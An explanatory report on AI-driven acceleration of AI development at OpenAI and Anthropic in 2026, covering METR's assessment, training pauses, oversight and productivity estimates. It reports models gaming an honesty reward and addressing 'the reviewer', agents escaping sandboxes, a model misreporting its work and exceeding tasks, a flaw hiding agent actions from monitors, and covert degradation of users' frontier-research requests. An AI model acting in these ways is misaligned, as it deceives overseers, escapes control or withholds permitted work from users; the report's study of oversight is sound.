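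Some of the most informative data may be too sensitive to publish, because a breakdown of compute could reveal a company's research plans. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting such data confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly. For now, companies choose what to release. Anthropic has reported that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

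Anthropic's index doesn't include figures on AI-generated ideas or AI-directed experiments, which the RAND analysts found missing across the industry. It counts a kind of task as AI-led regardless of whether Claude or the engineer came up with the idea, and regardless of whether the result was used in the next model.

In November 2026, METR published the closest outside look so far, an assessment based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR received data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It learned that research advances mainly with AI's help and much less through fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these will soon play a larger role. Globaia adds that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. These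 findings are compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, because the index includes routine tasks and a person still supervises at AL4. But they suggest the share would be lower if Anthropic weighted tasks by importance.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That makes it more independent than a company rating itself with its own model. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions.

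Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. The company also plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check the automation ratings against the underlying records, but outsiders could repeat the check only if Anthropic let the evaluators publish enough of their findings.

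## What do people still decide?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people remain in charge of making their models. OpenAI says its staff choose the research agenda, decide which ideas and findings to follow up, and make the final decisions on scaling, pausing and deployment. Anthropic similarly says that people are better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Such descriptions are easy to publish. The events of 2026 are better evidence, because both companies interrupted training at some expense and explained at least part of their reasoning.

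### The decisions that remain

The broadest decision is which capabilities to pursue. OpenAI chose to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the news site The Decoder quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as still wanting people "in charge and setting the goals". In spring 2026, Anthropic chose to put security ahead of new products, although agents could have kept building features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards.

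AI tools seem to make such choices more frequent. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to turn most of them down.

People also decide which behavior to reward in training, and they have to step in when the model learns something else. In February 2026, during the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also piling up disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the weights and changed the environments.

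How a company divides its computing power is partly a safety decision. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much inference compute as the activity it monitors, and that compute could have been used for experiments. When OpenAI had to move its work on Astra to more secure clusters, it moved safety and alignment work first, while much of the rest had to wait.

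People also still judge which results to trust, though they don't always do it well. Anthropic's automated monitors flag RL environments that a model could cheat in, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

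People also decide how much risk is acceptable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the 8.5% it didn't refuse to be acceptable given the model's other safeguards, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

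### Cheaper training that is harder to monitor

An invented case helps separate measurement from values. Suppose an agent looking for savings in reinforcement learning finds a change that cuts the cost of a run from $100 million to $85 million and leaves benchmark scores the same. But the model's chain of thought, the text it produces before acting, becomes terse and full of private abbreviations. Monitoring programs that check this text for signs that a model is about to cheat or break a rule can now interpret less of it.

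Anthropic tries hard not to reward or penalize a model's chain of thought during training, because doing so might teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. In spring 2026, it discovered that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought anyway.

The team in the example can measure much of what it needs to know. It plants 200 rule violations in test transcripts and counts how many the monitor catches. With the old training method the monitor misses 10, and with the new one it misses 40. A better monitor costs an extra $5 million and reduces the misses to 20. The new method with the better monitor therefore saves $10 million and lets through ten more violations. If a real run contains about as many violations as the test, the change pays for itself when a missed violation costs less, on average, than

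$10 million / 10 = $1 million.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is factual, and more testing could reduce it. Real violations may be rarer or harder to spot than the planted ones.

Measurements can't settle how much weight to give a missed violation. Most missed violations would probably be harmless, but one might be an attack on a hospital, which gains nothing from cheaper training. A company that gives the hospital's losses the same weight as its own savings could reject the change, while a company that counts only its own costs could accept it, even if both agreed on every measurement. They might also disagree about whether to use an average when weighing a small chance of disaster. An agent could make the decision if someone told it how much weight to give each kind of harm, but that person would have made the value judgement.

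People influence the outcome even earlier when they choose what to measure. If the agent's instructions mention only cost and benchmark scores, it will report a 15% saving and nobody will plant any violations.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to computer systems or parts of the internet that they had no permission to use, and both companies halted some of their work in response. For two weeks over the summer, OpenAI stopped RL training of its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned frontier run for longer, until 28 August, when it had new safety and security requirements in place.

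OpenAI stopped training again in September and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it restarted training.

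Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most of its RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor. The disclosure was a little awkward because twelve days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

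These pauses are good evidence that people can stop a training run and will accept a cost to do so. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. They are weaker evidence of control over the whole feedback loop, because a company can stop work on one model while continuing to develop others. After OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra on 7 August, the chips it used for RL on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week. The chips it used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of that fall. These percentages imply that the other models had been using

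0.85 × 0.592 / 0.172 ≈ 2.9

times as many chips as the Astra class, so total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI itself concludes that debates about the pace of AI should cover where the restricted compute goes.

The September pause probably came closer to interrupting the loop. OpenAI says it resumed both RL training and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. Without internal inference, a model can't write code or run experiments for its successor. Even so, both companies decided for themselves when to stop and what counted as safe enough to restart. They also keep much of that discretion for the future. For example, Anthropic's safety policy specifies a level of automated research at which the company commits to pursuing goals that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as ambitious but not binding.

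In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

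With this decision, OpenAI gave up a product just before its annual developer conference. But a release decision only controls who outside the company can use a model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. A model that fails to meet that bar could still help build its successor if the company judged the internal risk acceptable. The rules for internal use therefore matter more for weak RSI than the rules for release.

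### Who may use a model to build models

Anthropic has also decided to give outsiders less help with frontier development than its own staff get. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards against requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training or AI chip design. According to the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, the safeguards would make Claude less effective without telling the user, by altering the prompt or the model's internal processing (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

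Anthropic's reason was that recent models can accelerate their own development. Researchers objected strongly, especially to the secrecy, because a user who received poor code could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake or was holding back. Within days Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). It ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, which was still in force as of June 2026. Flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and developers who use Claude through its programming interface would get a reason (Fortune, 2026).

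Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had the policy backwards. If a company wants to slow down RSI, he wrote, it should stop using the top-ranked model for its own frontier work and let everybody else have it. The frontier would then not advance "by definition", and no single company would pull away. The first claim doesn't quite follow, since a competitor could use the model to build a better one. His point about power is harder to answer. Anthropic's restriction leaves the feedback loop running inside the company and makes it harder for others to start one. (Howard himself doesn't want to slow RSI down. He would rather open it up to as many people as possible.)

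### Approving more than anyone can read

Human control can mean doing the work, directing it, reviewing it or being able to stop it. As agents improve, people can have some of these kinds of control without the others. When Anthropic began using chips from AMD this year, Mythos got Claude running on them in three days with "basically no human intervention", according to a company video for investors that Willison transcribed. Earlier moves to a new kind of chip had taken dozens of engineers several months. People still chose the chips and the goal, so they directed the work even though they did almost none of it.

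Reviewing is harder for people to keep up. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in their heads. Anyone trying to read all the fixes closely would face the same difficulty. But the engineer could see that the errors had gone. Checking outcomes takes much less time than checking code and works well when the outcome is as easy to measure as an error rate, but it would not reveal a fix that also opened a security hole.

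Approval can become a formality without any change in the rules. If an engineer has two hours a day for review and receives ten changes, each gets 12 minutes. If the number rises to 80, each gets a minute and a half. The engineer still approves every change and can refuse any of them, but this oversight is nominal. Oversight is effective only if the reviewer would probably notice a serious fault and could act on it in time. A company could test this by slipping known faults into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

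Anthropic has already run into the problem twice. Human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Its teams also made RL environments faster than the company could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to the production environments for about a month. When people and programs examined the existing environments properly, they flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Many of those flagged had presumably passed some earlier check.

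Both companies have responded by automating more of the review. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since some very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer raises, and people who see too many may start to dismiss real warnings.

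In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sensible rule for people who can't read everything, because they can stop an agent without first understanding what it is doing. But they still depend on the system to alert them. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected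 its production safeguards, though the two organizations had not verified this.

Dean Ball's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares where this could lead to a sports car that teaches itself to fly and builds a joystick for the people inside. They can steer, and can explain to the public roughly what the car did, but they designed neither the flying machine nor the controls. One Anthropic employee describes a milder version of this experience, admitting to having "no idea what I've been up to anymore" on days when everything breaks.

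### Partners, overseers or a bottleneck

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who helped create the AI Scientist, describes the human role as changing from researcher to team lead to overseer. A researcher does much of the work, a team lead mainly directs it, and an overseer only reviews it and can stop it. OpenAI's researchers, who often run several agents at once and step in when they go wrong, are probably roughly at the team lead stage.

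The sequence resembles a career at Anthropic, where employees usually start with tasks that someone else has specified and get more open-ended ones as they gain experience. But if agents take over the early tasks, it isn't clear how future overseers will learn to recognize a bad result.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who both worked at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, argue that developers should aim for a partnership between people and AI instead of gradually withdrawing people. They call this "co-improvement": people and AI do research together and make each other better at it. The collaboration would cover everything from choosing problems and building benchmarks to designing experiments and analysing errors. They point out that AI became good at coding because developers deliberately trained it to code. They want developers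 to put the same effort into collaboration, with benchmarks that measure how well a model works with researchers and training data that improves the scores.

They think this would be faster as well as safer. Past breakthroughs, such as training models to reason on problems with checkable answers, took people a lot of work and many dead ends. People and AI currently have different strengths, so together they should find the next breakthrough sooner than either could alone. People who take part at every step also have more chances to notice if the research is heading toward harm.

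The safety argument is the stronger of the two. Weston and Foerster offer no experiment comparing joint research with automated research, and other studies give mixed evidence. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up on their ideas too early, which an experienced partner might have prevented, but the agents in the alignment study by Chen and colleagues did no better when they started from a human idea. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. As it does, a human partner will speed up the work less, and a company in a race will have less reason to wait for one.

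Some see people as the bottleneck. Anthropic argues that "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are promising, may be just another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Its co-founder Tom Brown expects Claude to discover compute multipliers, methods that get more capability from the same chips, "entirely by itself". Advocates of AI that learns from its own experience, quoted by Weston and Foerster, acknowledge that this approach gives people fewer opportunities to intervene and so requires a great deal of trust.

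The case for removing people is convincing for some decisions and not for others. If a model becomes better than its developers at predicting which experiment will work, having a person choose the experiment only slows the research down. But deciding how much weight to give harm to outsiders isn't a prediction, so better judgement about what will work wouldn't prevent a wrong answer. The two kinds of decision are hard to separate in practice. The change that saved $15 million in the invented example was a compute multiplier, and an agent allowed to adopt such changes by itself would also be deciding how well people can monitor the next model.

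## How much faster does AI make AI development?

Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them several times as productive, but the latest outside estimate is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did a year ago. Both could be true, because AI speeds up some tasks a great deal and others hardly at all. The speed-up is therefore smaller for a week's work than for a single task, and smaller still for developing a new model. Much of the disagreement about AI's effect comes from comparing figures for different scales of work.

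### Timing the same people with and without AI

In a randomized trial, chance decides which tasks people do with AI, so their own preferences can't explain the difference in average time with and without it. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. According to Fortune, it enlisted 16 experienced software engineers, who expected AI to make them faster. The engineers listed tasks in advance from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

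The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The engineers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, misjudging the effect by about 40 percentage points on average. They were using early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant because most newer figures rely on people's own estimates.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero change. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish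 in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI halves the total time, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two big tasks out of the trial, the other eight take 40 hours by hand and 36 with AI, and the trial records a saving of only 10%.

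METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Timing became less reliable because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR calls the results very weak evidence for how much AI's effect has grown. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning everyone the same tasks.

### What people report about their own work

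Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and companies can run them on their own staff, but the answers depend heavily on how people interpret the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate speed from value. It defined speed as how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value as how much more useful work a person produces with it, as judged by the person or the team.

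When AI makes minor jobs quick to do, it can speed up work by more than it increases the value produced. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish, in a 40-hour week, important work that would have taken 45 hours without it and some dashboards that would have taken 75. The engineer did 120 hours of work in 40, a speed-up of 3 times. But nobody would have spent 75 hours on those dashboards. If they are worth as much to the team as 15 hours of ordinary work, the week produced 60 hours' worth of value, a gain of only 1.5 times.

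METR's respondents reported a similar gap between speed and value. The median speed-up was 3 times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. For one, respondents estimated how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

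Even the estimates of value may be too high. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated a 1.3-times gain in value, but METR's trial in those same months found that AI slowed people down, though it studied different people. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also checked seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, which could have skewed the sample in either direction.

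Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic puts the average productivity gain among technical staff at about 4 times, compared with having no AI. Anthropic later described a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, whose median answer was also about 4 times. The poll asked about output on projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about all the tasks they do now, including that extra work.

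Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes several things a fourfold productivity gain could mean. It might mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, or that AI is worth as much to the company as quadrupling its staff. The strongest meaning, which the post calls "serial labor acceleration", is that AI is worth as much as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The post gives a low-confidence estimate that serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x, and suggests that well-informed employees would also say something closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

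More recent estimates are higher still. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI makes them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR collected these figures from informal Slack polls and interviews, so they have the same weaknesses as the earlier polls.

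Code output can be counted without relying on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. But the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. For example, an agent may write 300 lines to solve a problem that a careful engineer would solve in 50.

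### From more code to more finished software

Two studies counted output in ordinary software development. In one, He and colleagues (July 2026) found that 802 developers submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so it is closer to finished work than a line of code is, but reviewers may reject it, and agents may split one job into several pull requests.

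Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a similar problem with builds, the automatic step that turns code into a working program. Only 70.8% of builds now succeed, the lowest rate in five years, and less of the new code reaches production.

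Neither study covers a frontier AI company. Staff at such a company get the best models first and can adapt their tools to those models, so they may gain more than other developers. But a new model also needs experiments and long training runs, and writing code faster doesn't shorten them.

A simple formula explains why the gain shrinks. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

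overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The share has to be a share of the original time. If AI does half of the work 10 times as fast, p is 0.5 and s is 10, and the result is

1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

Even if AI did half the work of development instantly, development would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites it to explain why code review has become a bottleneck. In an extreme case, making a kernel 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the kernel accounted for so little of that time.

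The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate what share of the work AI sped up. If coding became 2.8 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have to be about 36% of the work behind a release. This figure is rough because the 180% increase is the top of a range and measures coding activity, which isn't quite the same as coding speed. If tools make some tasks 10 times as fast, those tasks would have to have taken about 83% of a person's time for that person to become 4 times as productive. This share seems high for researchers who spend many hours reading results, talking to colleagues and deciding what to try next.

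The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but that mix often changes. If trial runs become easy to set up, a researcher may run ten of them instead of spending a day working out which one is best, and the total gain can be larger than the formula predicts. Extra checking can make the gain smaller. During one optimization task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 additional experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a better measurement by chance. These runs add to the number of experiments, but somebody has to check them to notice that they found nothing.

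### From faster people to faster progress

The same reasoning applies to a whole company. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, so a company whose staff work four times as fast won't make four times as much progress with the same computing power.

Redwood Research makes a rough estimate of the difference. It assumes that

speed of research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (amount of experimental compute)^0.45.

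With the same compute, labour that is 4 times as fast makes research about 2.15 times as fast. The post then assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the remaining third from larger training runs, which don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and the post considers a labour exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. The same calculation gives very different results across this range:

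| Speed-up of labour | Progress if the exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 times | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

So uncertainty about how much AI speeds up labour matters about as much as uncertainty about how research works. If Anthropic's staff were really doing everything 12 times as fast by autumn 2026, the pace of progress would have almost tripled under the middle exponent.

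Anthropic thinks faster labour speeds up progress less than Redwood's formula implies. It estimated that the productivity gain from Mythos Preview would have to be roughly ten times larger, about 40-fold instead of fourfold, to double the pace of progress. Under Redwood's formula, a gain of about 5.3-fold would be enough. Anthropic based its estimate on an elasticity, the percentage change in progress for each 1% change in researchers' output, but the system card doesn't give the number. If a 40-fold gain doubles progress and the elasticity is constant, it must be about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Redwood suggests that Anthropic publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it privately.

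Anthropic has also seen the gap in particular projects. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

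### How Anthropic tests for a twofold acceleration

If AI greatly speeds up development, models should eventually start to improve faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't clearly show such an acceleration. Its best score has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, while agents went from a novelty to writing most of the code at some companies.

Anthropic tracks its own version of the ECI, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI), as part of its safety policy. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it speeds up AI progress dramatically, for instance by doubling the pace. The speedup must come from AI, because a company could also move faster by hiring people or buying chips.

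Anthropic's test first measures the overall pace of progress with the AECI, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new record, fits one straight line to their scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 15 points a year before the date and 27 points a year after, the ratio would be 1.8. A ratio near 1 would mean that progress hadn't accelerated, so Anthropic could be fairly sure that AI hadn't accelerated it either. If the ratio is high, Anthropic has to find out what caused the acceleration.

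For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI wasn't responsible for a twofold acceleration. Its most direct evidence is interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said AI hadn't helped them much. The details are confidential, though outside reviewers saw more of them. Anthropic also argued that earlier, weaker models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so any acceleration would be due to them. Redwood Research thinks this argument is backward, because if weaker models had already sped up progress a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

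The score is also imprecise for the best models, because few benchmarks are hard enough to test them. A different selection of benchmarks could change the slope of the trend, and one model above the trend is not enough to establish a new trend.

In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration and wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers. In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI, though its estimates of the overall pace had been rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

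### Has progress sped up since the summer?

An outside assessment of Anthropic, by METR in November, gives a higher estimate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, and says AI's share has been growing.

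The extra progress amounts to 0.9 times the old pace. "Most" of that could be anything from half to all, so AI adds 45 to 90% of the old pace, which is less than a doubling. But the confidence interval includes values well above 2, and the earlier period already benefited from some AI help, so the speedup compared with no AI at all could be larger. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious, writing that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it’s hard to say exactly how much", as ETV Bharat reported.

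The steady ECI and METR's finding conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on different models. The ECI covers released models from many companies, while METR also saw scores for three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. On the public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise hadn't changed. That argument no longer works for Anthropic once the internal models are included, but it could still be true of other developers.

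In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that results on real research tasks at OpenAI have been flat, which would mean there is little sign of recursive gain. But not all of OpenAI's figures are flat. GPT‑5.6 Sol did clearly better than its predecessor at writing kernels and debugging research systems, and agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose in the first half of 2026. Flat results on one set of tasks could also mean that AI has improved at routine work but not at the hardest parts. In that case staff might still be working faster, but further gains would be less likely.

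Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed the opposite in the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that progress had sped up since the summer of 2026 and that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He could see unreleased models that Naam couldn't. METR's later finding supports him about Anthropic, but it can't confirm his claim about the industry because METR examined only that one company. Amodei also had reasons to emphasize speed, since he was calling for a slowdown and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

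### How a steady trend can hide AI's contribution

Naam's argument has another weakness, which also affects any attempt to read AI's contribution directly from the ECI. The trend can stay steady while the effort behind it grows, because improvements usually get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of staff at frontier companies grew by 2 to 3 times a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's supply of AI chips grows by about 3.3 times a year. In their own calculation, they assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. On that assumption, tripling research effort each year keeps efficiency growing at the same rate but doesn't speed it up.

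Suppose a company puts in 100 units of research effort one year and gains 15 ECI points, or 0.15 points per unit. By the next year, the easy ideas have gone and each unit yields only 0.05 points. The company has doubled its staff and chips, which gives it 200 units and would produce

200 × 0.05 = 10 points.

Suppose an AI lab gains 15 points on a benchmark in one year. The next year, its staff put in 200 units of effort, which would yield only 10 points without AI. But its agents increase the effective effort by half, to 300 units, so the lab gains 15 points again. The two years look identical on a chart, even though AI produced a third of the second year's progress and progress would have slowed without it.

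Anthropic's first step can therefore rule out an acceleration, but it can't rule out that AI is making up for diminishing returns elsewhere. It is also possible to credit AI with progress that came from other inputs. Without any help from agents, the company would have gained the same 15 points if it had tripled its staff and chips to 300 units, and progress would have sped up if it had quadrupled them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how much each input grew and how productive it was. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but extra staff, more experiments and human insight could each explain part of it, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR separated their effects from AI's.

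## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

The feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, according to the most detailed published estimate. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each step up in model capability adds only a little over half as much to research as it would need to for progress to keep speeding up by itself. The estimate is very uncertain, and replacing one of its inputs with another published figure reverses the conclusion.

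### From efficiency to capability and back

The model starts from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory, researchers improve a technology, and each improvement affects how hard the next one is. Past discoveries provide tools for new ones, but they also use up the easy ideas. Here the technology is the training algorithm, which researchers improve by raising its algorithmic efficiency. By one simple measure, the training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

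Whether growth speeds up depends on the percentage by which a 1% gain in an algorithm's efficiency raises the amount of improvement the same researchers add each year. This percentage is called the elasticity. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, so steady growth has taken more and more research.

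AI adds another loop. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, the more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort makes the algorithms more efficient again. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1.

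The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency grows in the long run for each 1% growth in research effort. Research effort includes people, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI agents. The return already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

Feedback below the threshold still helps. If the product is 0.5, an outside boost that makes algorithms 1% more efficient leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the product is above 1, each round brings a larger gain than the last, even if the company adds no staff or chips.

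### Putting numbers into the model

Of the three elasticities, the best measured is how much capability rises with efficiency. Across models, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with a rise of 6.5 points on the ECI, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. On that assumption, gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more efficiency (1/6.5).

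They estimate the return to research by comparing growth rates. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.

The remaining elasticity, x, is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. The condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1,

so x has to be at least about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

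Nobody has measured x directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and set it against the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Spread evenly over those points, the gain is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

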